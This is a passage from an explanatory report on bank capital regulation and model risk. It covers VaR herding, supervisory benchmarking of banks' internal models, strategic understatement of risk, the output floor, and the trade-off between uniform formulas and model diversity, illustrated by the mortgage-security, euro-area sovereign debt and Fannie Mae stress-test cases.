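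Yet the models failed at the same time. The six banks had 16 exceptions in total, where correct models would have produced about 36, and 14 of the 16 came in those three months of 1998. At one bank, the losses exceeded VaR by more than three times the average VaR. When volatility suddenly rose, five of the six banks had exceptions, even though their daily figures had shown little correlation. Low correlation between models in ordinary times is therefore weak evidence that they don't share a blind spot.

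Berkowitz and O'Brien also fitted a standard statistical model of changing volatility (GARCH) to each bank's past trading results. Although this model used no information about the bank's positions, it forecast losses at least as well as the bank's own model, with a lower VaR on average. In the crisis months, the GARCH figure rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaR ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than before. Berkowitz and O'Brien mostly blamed the difficulty of modelling tens of thousands of positions. Jorion suggested that the Basel rules had forced the banks to use models that reacted slowly.

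The flat VaR figures may not be evidence against herding, because the banks may have sold assets to stay within their VaR limits. A bank that sells just enough to do so will report a steady VaR even as volatility doubles, much as the Wall Street firms in Adrian and Shin's study kept VaR in line with equity in 2008. The data on the six banks can't separate differences between models from differences between positions, or from trades made to stay within a limit.

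### Jorion's reply to the herding critics

Jorion used the same six banks to answer Persaud and others who had blamed VaR for the turmoil of 1998. Banks with opposite positions can trade with each other, so the selling loop needs banks with similar positions. Jorion found a low average correlation, 0.12, between the six banks' daily trading results. Daily results can understate how similar the banks' positions are, because banks don't all book the losses from one event on the same day. Berkowitz and O'Brien found correlations about twice as high over five-day periods.

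Jorion also pointed out that investment banks and hedge funds were outside the Basel rules, and that commercial banks had far more capital than the rules required. A higher capital charge would have used up some of that surplus without forcing the banks to sell.

The most persuasive part of the reply is its evidence that the market risk charge responded slowly. Jorion calculated what the charge would have been for fixed positions in American shares, Treasury notes and the dollar-German mark exchange rate. In 1998 the charge on shares rose gradually. With historical simulation, it peaked at the end of November, after the crisis had ended. With the fastest estimator that the rules allowed, the previous day's VaR would have overridden the sixty-day average only after a market move of nearly 33 standard deviations.

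This is strong evidence that the capital charge did not force the selling of 1998, but weaker evidence that traders' limits did not. The rules linked those limits to the regulatory VaR, so the limits should also have responded slowly, but a trading desk could watch a faster measure alongside it. Jorion concludes that no evidence supports the claim that VaR-based risk management destabilises the financial system, but a study of capital charges cannot support so broad a conclusion.

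### Identical portfolios, different answers

Supervisors began giving banks the same hypothetical portfolios to compare their models without differences in positions affecting the results. In the first such exercise, with 15 international banks, the standard deviation of capital requirements was 31% of the mean (Basel Committee, 2013). It fell to 23% when the Committee replaced the multipliers set by supervisors with a multiplier of three for every bank, so about a quarter of the spread came from supervisors' choices and the rest from the models.

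A second exercise, in June 2013, covered 17 banks from nine countries and used more complicated positions. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital requirement for the portfolio combining all the ordinary test positions ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The standard deviation was 26% of the mean, and applying the same multiplier to every bank no longer reduced it.

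Much of the room for disagreement was in how far the banks expected losses on different positions to offset one another. Combining all positions in one portfolio reduced VaR by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank. If the separate VaRs added up to €100 million, the bank with the smallest reduction would report €40 million and the bank with the largest would report €13 million.

The Basel Committee also recalculated VaR using the same data period, scaling and method of reading off the 1% loss for every bank. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from the daily gains and losses that each bank had calculated for the test portfolios, which depended on many small decisions about pricing and data. A regulator who prescribes only these settings therefore leaves most of the differences in place.

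The Basel Committee accepted part of the herding argument. It said some diversity in modelling was desirable, because banks that all modelled the same way could create additional instability. It also thought too much variation would undermine confidence in capital ratios, but it did not say how much was too much.

In July 2013 the Committee published a companion exercise on lending. The 32 participating banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but they assigned different default probabilities and loss rates to them. For the most extreme banks, these differences were enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by about two percentage points.

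Differences in the level of banks' VaR estimates do little to prevent herding. Suppose one bank's model gives a VaR of $15 million for a portfolio and another's gives $30 million, and each bank sets its limit at its own figure. If turbulence raises both estimates by half, each bank has to sell a third of its holding. The sales would be more spread out if the estimates rose by different percentages or at different times. Most of the identical-portfolio exercises ran for about two weeks, so they couldn't measure those differences directly.

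### The latest European results

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for banks in the European Union, repeats the test every year. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banking groups with approved market risk models. The EBA measures dispersion as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. At a dispersion of 14%, a bank at the upper quartile reports a figure about a third higher than a bank at the lower quartile does for the same portfolio.

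| Measure | Average dispersion | Upper quartile divided by lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities-based part of the standardised approach | 8% | 1.17 |
| VaR | 14% | 1.33 |
| Stressed VaR | 27% | 1.74 |
| Incremental risk charge (defaults and downgrades) | 43% | 2.51 |

Much of the dispersion in stressed VaR arises because each bank picks the year of crisis data that suits its own portfolio. Among the 22 banks that used a period including 2008–09, dispersion for shares was 18%, compared with 32% for all banks.

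The choices that determine how fast VaR responds are more alike. According to the EBA, 67% of the banks use historical simulation, 57% use the minimum window of one year, and 77% give every day in the window equal weight. Windows longer than two years are very unusual. Many European banks would therefore add and drop the same bad days from their data on the same dates. But banks that used the same type of model still got different results. Among the 29 banks that used only historical simulation, dispersion for shares was 15%, only slightly below the 18% for the whole group.

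Average VaR dispersion was 18% in the 2020 exercise, rose to 27% in 2021 and fell to 14% by 2024. The EBA attributes the rise to the pandemic's market volatility, which had entered the models' data and widened the differences between them. If every model had responded in the same proportion, dispersion would not have changed. The rise is therefore modest evidence that European models don't all react in the same way, even though many banks use similar settings.

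### Useful diversity or self-interest

Different models protect a banking system if their errors are independent, because some banks will then hold too much capital while others hold too little. They offer much less protection if most of the errors lead banks to hold too little.

The size of the spread doesn't show which of these is the case. Suppose a group of loans has a true default probability of 1.5%. Ten banks whose estimates range from 1% to 2% may be right on average, but the spread would be the same if their estimates ranged from 0.5% to 1.5% and none of them were too cautious. Comparing each bank with the median bank, as the EBA does, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the median would also be too low.

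National supervisors investigate banks whose estimates deviate from the benchmark. In their latest assessments of 39 banks, 25 had estimates in line with the benchmark, nine had estimates that were too low and five had estimates that were too high. The supervisors accepted the banks' explanations for all but two of the deviations. The difference between nine and five is small, and so is the sample, so this is weak evidence that banks tend to estimate too low.

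Better tests compare banks' estimates with later outcomes, or compare banks that had more to gain from a low estimate with banks that had less. Three such studies all found that self-interest affected the estimates.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares German corporate loans under banks' internal credit risk models with loans that were still under fixed risk weights at the same time. The comparison was possible because German banks began using the models in 2007 and moved their loan portfolios to them one after another. The default rates that banks estimated for their capital requirements were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often.

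Under the Basel formula, a corporate loan with a default probability of 1.5% has a risk weight of about 106%, compared with 92% at a probability of 1%. A bank that reports 1% for a loan whose actual probability is 1.5% therefore holds about an eighth less capital than it should.

Loans under fixed weights went through the same 2008 crisis, which weakens the defence that the models understated risk because nobody foresaw it. The banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their regulatory estimates implied. The understatement was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

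In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. They used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together and each estimates the risk for its regulator. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of default probability differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

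Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital made lower risk estimates than well-capitalised banks, and that these estimates explained less of the interest rate on the loans. The lower estimates were therefore less informative, so better information about some borrowers does not explain them.

Trading books show the same pattern. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted how often large banks' losses exceeded the banks' own VaR. If a bank measures its risk honestly, this should happen on 1% of days, however much capital the bank has. But banks whose equity had fallen had losses above their VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain.

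A bank can gain by under-reporting its VaR, even though exceptions raise the multiplier. Suppose it reports a VaR 20% below the true figure. With normal returns, it should expect about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.75 under the Basel schedule. The charge is then 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 times the true VaR, the same as if the bank had reported accurately. But until the exceptions have occurred, the charge is 20% lower, which may appeal to a bank that is short of capital this quarter.

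These results are consistent with the overcautious figures of 1998 to 2000. The six American banks had capital to spare at the time, so an inflated VaR did them little harm. Understatement appears when capital is scarce. Because banks tend to lose capital in the same downturns, they have reason to understate risk at the same time, even if their models have nothing in common.

None of the three studies estimates how much of the variation between banks is strategic. The Basel exercises show that much of it comes from routine technical choices, which a bank can make for good reasons. But the three studies undermine the idea that letting banks choose their own methods is enough to make their errors cancel out.

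### Limits on what banks may assume

Regulators responded by giving banks fewer modelling choices. The Basel Committee's 2013 plans included fixing the data period and weighting scheme for market risk models, giving less credit for offsetting positions, and no longer letting banks scale up one-day losses to ten days. Several of these changes later went into the rules based on expected shortfall.

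The 2013 exercise also showed how a minimum can be badly designed. Ten of the banks modelled hedged positions in securitised debt, for which the rules set a floor under the internal model's result. The banks computed this supposedly standardised floor from their own estimates of default and loss, and it varied more between them than any of the model results it was meant to limit.

For lending, the Basel Committee's December 2017 reforms set minimum values for banks' inputs. The lowest default probability a bank may use for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. On the standard assumptions for a corporate loan, this lifts the lowest possible risk weight from about 14% to about 20%. The reforms also stopped banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to large companies and other banks.

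The EBA has worked since 2016 to standardise how European banks estimate credit risk. According to the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), banks' estimates of default probability became more alike between 2015 and 2024 for some types of loan, while their estimates of loss after default show no clear trend. These comparisons use each bank's own borrowers, so some of the remaining variation reflects real differences in risk.

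European banks also estimate default probabilities for accounting purposes, and these are usually lower than the regulatory estimates. At the median bank, the accounting figure for ordinary corporate loans under the advanced approach was 81% of the regulatory figure. Mandatory safety margins probably explain part of the gap, which suggests that regulation now pushes the estimates up. The EBA was still concerned about retail lending, where some banks' estimates have risen less than default rates since 2022.

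### The output floor

The 2017 reforms also set an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approaches. The European Union is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $200 billion under the standardised approaches and $120 billion under its internal models, and must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Based on its models alone, it would need $12 billion. The floor is 72.5% of $200 billion, or $145 billion, so the bank must hold $14.5 billion. If it lowers its default estimates until its modelled figure falls to $100 billion, it must still hold $14.5 billion.

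A second bank has the same standardised total, but its models give $170 billion, so it must hold $17 billion. It can still cut that requirement by $2.5 billion if it lowers its estimates until the total reaches $145 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk, but a bank whose modelled total is above the floor still has a reason to understate it.

The floor also removes differences between banks' estimates that may have been honest. Two banks whose models give risk-weighted assets of $110 billion and $135 billion both end up at $145 billion. While the floor applies, each new loan adds 72.5% of its standardised weight to the total, whatever the model's estimate. If a safe loan with a model weight of 30% and a risky one with a model weight of 110% both have a standardised weight of 100%, each adds $72.5 million to risk-weighted assets for every $100 million lent.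 The risky loan pays more interest, so every bank at the floor has a reason to prefer it.

### The return of the standardised approach

Many European banks are moving away from internal models. The EBA reports that less than half of performing exposures by value are now under the internal ratings-based approach, although the share is 57.6% at the largest institutions. For market risk, the EBA expects most banks that now use internal models to switch to the standardised approach when the new rules begin. It has cancelled the 2026 comparison of internal models to concentrate on the standardised calculations.

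The standardised approach works if the aim is comparability. Dispersion under its main part was 8% in the 2025 exercise. This remaining dispersion comes from banks' own calculations of how sensitive their positions are to market prices, and from different readings of the rules. The EBA (2026) found problems with how banks translated currencies and assigned shares to industry sectors, and marked seven banks for further review.

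But the 8% measures only how closely the banks follow the formula, not whether the formula is right. When each bank had its own model, a supervisor could at least notice that one bank estimated far more risk in a position than the others and ask why. A single formula removes that clue, along with most of the opportunity to understate risk. The case for uniformity is strongest where banks have the most to gain from a low estimate and outcomes are too rare to show quickly that the estimate was too low. But regulators also have the least data in those cases for getting a common formula right.

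### The American proposals of March 2026

Unlike the Basel agreement, the American proposals would drop internal models for lending but keep them for market risk.

In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) explained why he voted against the package as a member of the Federal Reserve's board. The proposal has no output floor for market risk and would instead cap the requirement at the standardised result. Suppose the standardised approach requires $10 billion. A bank whose model gives $6 billion would hold $6 billion, whereas a floor of 72.5%, applied to this charge alone, would require $7.25 billion. A bank whose model gives $13 billion would hold $10 billion.

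A model could therefore lower the charge below the standardised figure but never raise it above that figure. Supervisors could still reject a model, and too many exceptions would still count against it. The combination is still odd for anyone worried about either problem, because it keeps the freedom that banks have used to understate risk and discards the higher estimates that might have offset the understatement.

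Barr also objected to ending the double calculation of risk-weighted assets at the largest banks, because the two methods assess risk differently and the standardised calculation is fairly simple for a large bank to run. When a bank has to meet its requirement under both methods, a risk that one underestimates may still raise the requirement through the other. Applying two methods to every bank gives some protection against a shared blind spot without letting each bank choose the answer it prefers, though both methods can miss the same risk.

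Barr said the package, together with planned changes to the stress tests, would lower the main capital requirement of the largest banks by 4.8%. The Federal Reserve had not held its final vote at the start of December 2026, so the cap and the single calculation could still change.

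## How one official formula can lead banks into the same losses

Requiring every bank to use the regulator's formula stops banks from understating their risk by choosing a convenient model, but it also exposes them all to the regulator's mistakes. If the formula requires too little capital for some asset, that asset becomes more profitable for all banks at once, and they buy more of it. They then all lose money when the asset proves riskier than the formula assumed, even if no bank is forced to sell.

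### Two assets with the same risk

Suppose property loans and business loans are equally risky. Each earns a margin of 1% a year after funding costs and average losses, and each loses 4% of its value in an occasional bad year. Their bad years are unrelated. Regulators require capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets, and they weight business loans at 100% but property loans at only 20%.

A bank with $10 billion of capital can then hold $100 billion of business loans and earn $1 billion a year, or hold $500 billion of property loans and earn $5 billion. It will prefer property loans, and so will its competitors. As they compete for borrowers, the margin on property loans falls, but business loans don't become equally attractive until it reaches 0.2%. The cheap credit draws in more property borrowers, so the stock of underpriced loans grows. A cautious bank that stays out will report a lower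 return on capital than its rivals as long as nothing goes wrong.

In a bad year for property, a bank with $500 billion of property loans loses $20 billion, twice its capital. A bank with $100 billion of business loans would lose $4 billion in a bad year for business and survive. If the formula has led ten banks to hold property loans as the first bank did, all ten fail, even though each had a capital ratio of 10% the year before.

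Now suppose the ten banks use their own models, which are just as bad. Five underestimate the risk of property loans, and the other five underestimate the risk of business loans. A bad year for either type of loan ruins the five banks that underestimated its risk. Over a long period, the average number of failures is the same as before. But unless both bad years coincide, five banks are left to lend and to take over the failed banks' customers.

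A cruder rule can limit the damage. If capital must also be at least 5% of total assets, whatever their weights, a bank with $10 billion of capital can hold at most $200 billion of property loans. A bad year then costs it at most $8 billion, and it survives. This works even if the regulator doesn't know which weight is wrong. Without such a limit, an error in a standardised weight can affect many banks, and the output floor now extends that error to banks that use internal models.

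### Highly rated mortgage securities

From 2002, American regulators gave most mortgage-backed securities rated AAA or AA a risk weight of 20%, and most mortgages a weight of 50%. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of the securities. It could therefore sell its mortgages, buy highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages, and cut the capital it needed for these holdings by 60% while still depending on the same housing market.

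A lower weight was reasonable in principle. Holders of the junior securities in each pool take the first losses, so the senior ones are safer than the mortgages behind them. But the weight depended on ratings from a few agencies, which all underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and the capital rules carried that error into banks' capital requirements. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

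The ratings may have been less wrong than that figure suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracked privately issued residential mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost an average of $2.30 per $100. That is a small error for a rating agency, but it is more than the $1.60 of capital that a bank needed for every $100. Securities that repackaged the junior pieces of other pools did far worse, though many were also rated AAA. These repackaged securities were a main reason UBS lost about $19 billion on American housing in 2007.

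The case gives less support to the theory's claim that every bank buys the underpriced asset. Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz, in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much across Banks?* (2014), found that the typical American bank held a trivial amount of these securities. Banks with large holdings tended to be active in creating the securities, and they did worse in the crisis. All American banks could use the low risk weight, so it alone can't explain why some held so much more than others. American banks also had to meet a limit on total leverage, which made low risk weights less valuable to them than to European banks that had no such limit.

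### Government debt in the euro area

The European Union's rules gave a risk weight of zero to euro debt issued by any euro-area government, so German and Greek debt had the same weight despite their different risks. The Basel Committee's table would have given a government with an A rating a weight of 20%, but the Committee let supervisors set a lower weight for government debt in domestic currency.

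In the mid-2000s, ten-year Greek bonds paid roughly 0.3 percentage points more than German ones. A bank that held €10 billion of Greek bonds instead of German ones earned about €30 million more a year, and it didn't need to hold capital against either. The same amount of ordinary corporate loans would have required €800 million of capital.

In March 2012 Greece cut the face value of its bonds held by private investors by 53.5%. Greek banks lost about €38 billion, more than all their core capital, and needed a rescue. Banks in Cyprus lost about €4.5 billion, almost a quarter of the country's annual GDP.

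Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen, in *The "Greatest" Carry Trade Ever?* (2015), used share prices to infer which banks were exposed to the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Euro-area banks' shares tended to rise and fall with these bonds, especially at banks with low capital ratios and high risk-weighted assets, the banks that gain most from an asset with a risk weight of zero. But Acharya and Steffen also found signs that governments in the weaker countries pressed their own banks to buy the bonds. The European Central Bank also accepted the bonds as collateral, so they were useful to banks whatever their risk weight. The zero weight probably contributed to the losses, but nobody can say by how much.

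In 2017 the Basel Committee published a discussion paper on raising the risk weights for government debt, but could not agree on a change. Governments would have to approve the correction, and they benefit from the current weights because they can borrow more cheaply when banks need no capital to lend to them.

### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to support home lending, buy mortgages and either keep them or guarantee securities backed by them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. The law required them to have capital equal to 2.5% of the assets on their balance sheets but only 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. Bank capital rules gave Fannie Mae's securities a risk weight of 20%, so a bank that exchanged $100 of mortgages for a security backed by them cut its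 capital requirement from $4 to $1.60. Fannie Mae needed another 45 cents for its guarantee, so the total capital required for the same mortgages fell to $2.05.

In 1992, Congress added a requirement based on a stress test and assigned a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to write it, which took almost a decade. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs what went wrong, concentrating on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the two companies' business.

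The test measured whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe housing losses and interest rate changes, plus 30% for management and operational risks. OFHEO based the housing losses on the worst regional episode it could identify, which involved loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then used a statistical model to project defaults from features such as the age of a loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the house was now worth less than the debt. OFHEO estimated this model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, wrote its equations and coefficients into the rule, and never estimated it again.

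In each of the 24 quarters the rule was in force, both companies reported more capital than the test required. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag had concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still showed that both had more than enough capital to withstand ten years of stress. On 6 September the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

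Frame and colleagues gave the default model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, to separate its errors from errors in the scenario. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years in both 2007 and 2008, when the actual rates were about 2% and 2.5%. Re-estimating the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of data cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The size of a loan relative to the value of the house had become a much stronger predictor of default. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan was more than 90% of the value of the house was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was under 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

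A third version added information that OFHEO had left out. Local unemployment and county-level house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and the quality of the loan's paperwork made little difference. The researchers ran all three versions through OFHEO's stress scenario and compared the projected losses with the 0.45% minimum.

| Version of the model | First projected net losses | Losses first exceed 0.45% | Projected losses when the government took over |
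|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | End of 2006 | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

These mortgages came to roughly $3.9 trillion, so the published model projected losses of about $20 billion where the best version projected $144 billion.

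The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test and by almost 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumption that prices would rise by 2% over the first two and a half years, because mortgages are most likely to default when they are fairly new. They don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee a national fall that had no precedent in the data. With the actual fall in prices and the best version of the model, projected losses would have reached 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

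No version of the test would have detected the danger much earlier, because the test covered only mortgages already on the companies' books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. OFHEO had considered adding future business, but Congress's auditors advised against it in 2002 because any assumption about future loans would be speculative.

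Frame and colleagues therefore don't put a single figure on how much the outdated model contributed to the failure. Re-estimating the model would have brought the warning forward by about nine months, and better variables and a harsher scenario would have brought it forward further. Even a warning in 2006 might not have saved the companies. To raise so much capital quickly, they would have had to issue shares, charge much higher fees or cut back their business. Raising fees or cutting back would have made mortgages scarcer just as the housing market turned.

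OFHEO had legal and political reasons not to change the model. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone to apply it, and OFHEO took this to mean publishing every equation and coefficient. Any material change then had to go through formal rulemaking. The companies also spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007 and had great influence in Congress, which set OFHEO's budget every year. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the model captured poorly, but they don't measure whether the companies did so.

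This case differs from the two involving risk weights because the stress test hardly ever determined how much capital the companies needed. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while the simple minimum ranged from 3% to 4.5%. The test did harm mainly by reassuring people. The flat 0.45% charge was closer to a mispriced risk weight, since it was the same for safe and risky mortgages. The case is strong evidence that a fixed model becomes less accurate as the world changes. It is only weak evidence that different models would have kept the two companies from failing together, because by law both dealt only in mortgages, so a national housing crash would have hurt both anyway.

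### How safer banks can make a riskier system

Even a formula that measures each bank's risk correctly can make banks fail together. Regulators usually encourage diversification, and a capital rule based on VaR rewards it, because gains on one asset may offset losses on another. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely.

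The model has two banks and two unrelated assets. Suppose each asset is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and a bank fails if its assets are worth less than the $10 it owes. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing. Because the assets are unrelated, the chance that both banks fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it fails when the average of the two values is below $10, or when their sum is below $20. These combinations form a triangle with two sides of 20 inside a square with sides of 100, so the probability is (½ × 20 × 20)/(100 × 100), or 2%. Each bank's chance of failure has fallen from 10% to 2%. But the banks now hold identical portfolios, so both fail whenever one does, and the chance of a joint failure has doubled from 1% to 2%.

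The added joint failures happen when one asset does terribly and the other does only slightly better. If the assets are worth $2 and $15, a bank that held only the second would survive. If two banks each hold half of both assets, each has $8.50 and both fail.

That alone doesn't make diversification a bad idea. With separate assets, there is an 18% chance that exactly one bank fails and a 1% chance that both do. With identical portfolios, there is a 2% chance that both fail and no chance that only one does. If a joint failure costs society C times as much as a single failure, the expected cost, measured in single failures, is 0.18 + 0.01C with separate assets and 0.02C with identical portfolios. Separate assets are therefore better only if C is more than 18.

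Banks can also choose something in between. The formulas in Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, can be applied to a case where one bank holds 60% of the first asset and 40% of the second, and the other bank does the reverse.

| Portfolios | Each bank's chance of failure | Chance that both fail | Expected cost if a joint failure costs four times a single one |
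|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 1% | 0.220 |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.075 |
| Half of each asset | 2% | 2% | 0.080 |

Moving from identical portfolios to the 60/40 split barely raises each bank's risk but cuts the chance of a joint failure by a sixth, so full diversification stops being best as soon as a joint failure costs more than two separate ones. Wagner found that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low, but in this example a very low degree is best only if a crisis is very costly, as the break-even multiple of 18 indicates.

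Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues named the conflict in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). They set the cost of k simultaneous failures at k to the power s. If s is 1, ten failures at once cost the same as ten failures spread over time, and the regulator can make each bank as safe as possible. If s is 2, ten failures at once cost 100 times as much as one, and the regulator should accept slightly riskier banks in exchange for more variety among them. The table's last column uses s = 2, so two simultaneous failures cost four times as much as one.

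In simulations with more banks and assets, Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost depended largely on how far the average portfolio was from the one safest for a single bank, and on how much the banks' portfolios differed from one another. They suggested that regulators reward "diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks in a different way from the others. A uniform capital formula does not encourage this, because it bases a bank's requirement on its own portfolio, regardless of how many other banks hold the same one.

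Cadenas and colleagues replied that the downside of diversification disappears if regulators measure risk by VaR. In the example above, the 99% VaR, measured as the shortfall below the $10 debt, falls from $9 for a bank with one asset to about $2.93 for a bank with half of each. VaR for the two banks combined doesn't increase either, but this measure doesn't show whether a loss ruins one bank or both, because the banks together hold one unit of each asset however they divide them. Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation of joint failures. Their result is better read as a warning about VaR, since the banks could lower their measured risk by becoming identical.

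It is harder to establish how far this has happened in practice. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, observed that small, specialised institutions had given way to very large ones with similar activities in the same global markets, and complained that the new Basel rules ignored the problem. Bankers also copy one another, so capital rules are not the only possible cause. Economists have looked for growing similarity among American banks since the stress tests began.

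### Four risk models in a simulated insurance market

Simulations let researchers rerun a financial crisis with a different number of risk models, which is impossible with a real crisis. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) simulated insurers that cover catastrophes such as hurricanes and earthquakes. They were concerned about Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, which require certified risk models. Most insurers buy these models from a few specialist firms. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda, the share that relied on a single supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

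The simulated market has 20,000 properties in four regions. A catastrophe hits each region about once every 33 years and destroys at least a quarter of the insured value there. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and dividends, and can buy cover from reinsurers, which insure the insurers. Before accepting a new customer, a firm uses its risk model to estimate the loss from a one-in-200 catastrophe and checks that its capital is at least twice that estimate. Firms that can't pay their claims go bankrupt, and new ones enter.

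Each risk model in the simulation is designed to underestimate the risk in one region by a factor of two and overestimate it in the other three by the same factor. The four models are equally accurate overall and differ only in which region's risk they underestimate. The researchers first gave all firms the same model, then split them equally among two models, then three, then four. They ran each arrangement 400 times, with each run lasting 333 simulated years, and used the same catastrophes in all four.

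The total number of bankruptcy episodes hardly changed, but the large ones became much rarer.

| Number of risk models in use | Episodes in which more than 10% of firms failed | Same, without reinsurers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 |

The simulated market had about ten large episodes per run with one model and about four with four models. The ten banks with their two kinds of loan showed the same pattern, where different errors spread the failures out. The market also served customers better with four models. It had about 68 insurers on average, compared with 52 under a single model, which left about 50% more properties uninsured. Insurers also had more spare capital with four models, though premiums hardly changed.

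Reinsurers reduced the number of large episodes when all firms used the same model, but increased it when firms used two or more models. A reinsurer's failure can cause its customers to fail, so firms with different models may still fail together because of their reinsurance contracts. Lowering the safety margin made far more difference than changing the number of models. When firms needed only enough capital to cover the estimated loss once, the number of large episodes rose to 22,486 with one model and 10,323 with four. In this simulated market, four models with that lower capital requirement led to many more large episodes than one model with twice the requirement.

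Heinrich and colleagues describe the setting as entirely hypothetical and did not fit it to data from a real insurance market. They also built the risk models so that no two underestimate the same region, which explains part of the benefit of diversity. Real models often share data and methods, and if all four underestimated hurricanes in Florida, using four would help much less. Firms in the simulation also never change their model after a disaster or check it against a second model.

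For a regulator, the most important feature of the simulation is that its four models are equally accurate. This isolates the effect of diversity, but a regulator may have to choose between one good model for everyone and several that are worse on average. The simulation can't show how much accuracy would be worth giving up for more diversity.

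## Why the Federal Reserve withheld its stress test models and then published them

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published every equation in its stress test and then found the test very hard to change. The Federal Reserve, which built its own test after the financial crisis, kept most of the details secret and revised its models when it saw fit. It defended this practice for more than a decade, but published the models in October 2025 after banks sued it. The Fed has now argued for both policies, and it still accepts many of its earlier arguments against disclosure.

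### What outsiders could see

Each year the Fed published the stress test scenario by 15 February and each bank's projected losses, revenue and capital ratios in June. From 2013 it also published a framework that explained how it designed its scenarios. But it withheld the equations and coefficients it used to calculate the results, such as the loss on a particular bank's credit cards if unemployment reached 10%.

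Banks had a general description of that step, which until 2018 was an appendix to the annual results. In 2019 the Fed added a policy statement on how it develops and validates its models, and began "enhanced disclosure" of the models' structure, their key variables, and the loss rates they gave for some hypothetical portfolios of corporate and consumer loans. For example, if the Fed disclosed a loss rate of 10% for one hypothetical set of credit card accounts and 20% for a riskier set, a bank whose customers were somewhere between the two in risk could guess that its own loss rate was between 10% and 20%. But it couldn't calculate how much more capital it would need if it lent to slightly riskier people.

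A bank that disliked the scenario published in February could not sell loans to avoid it, because the Fed applied the scenario to balance sheets from the previous 31 December. Knowing the models would have helped banks more, because most models carried over from one year to the next and a bank could have arranged its business around them in advance.

### Gaming and copying

The Fed mainly worried that banks would copy the models or game them if it published them. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, explained the first worry in an April 2013 speech. Bernanke argued that every model has blind spots, and that if banks adopted the Fed's models instead of developing their own, a single error could affect them all. This danger is called "model monoculture", meaning that so many institutions rely on one model that its errors become errors of the whole system.

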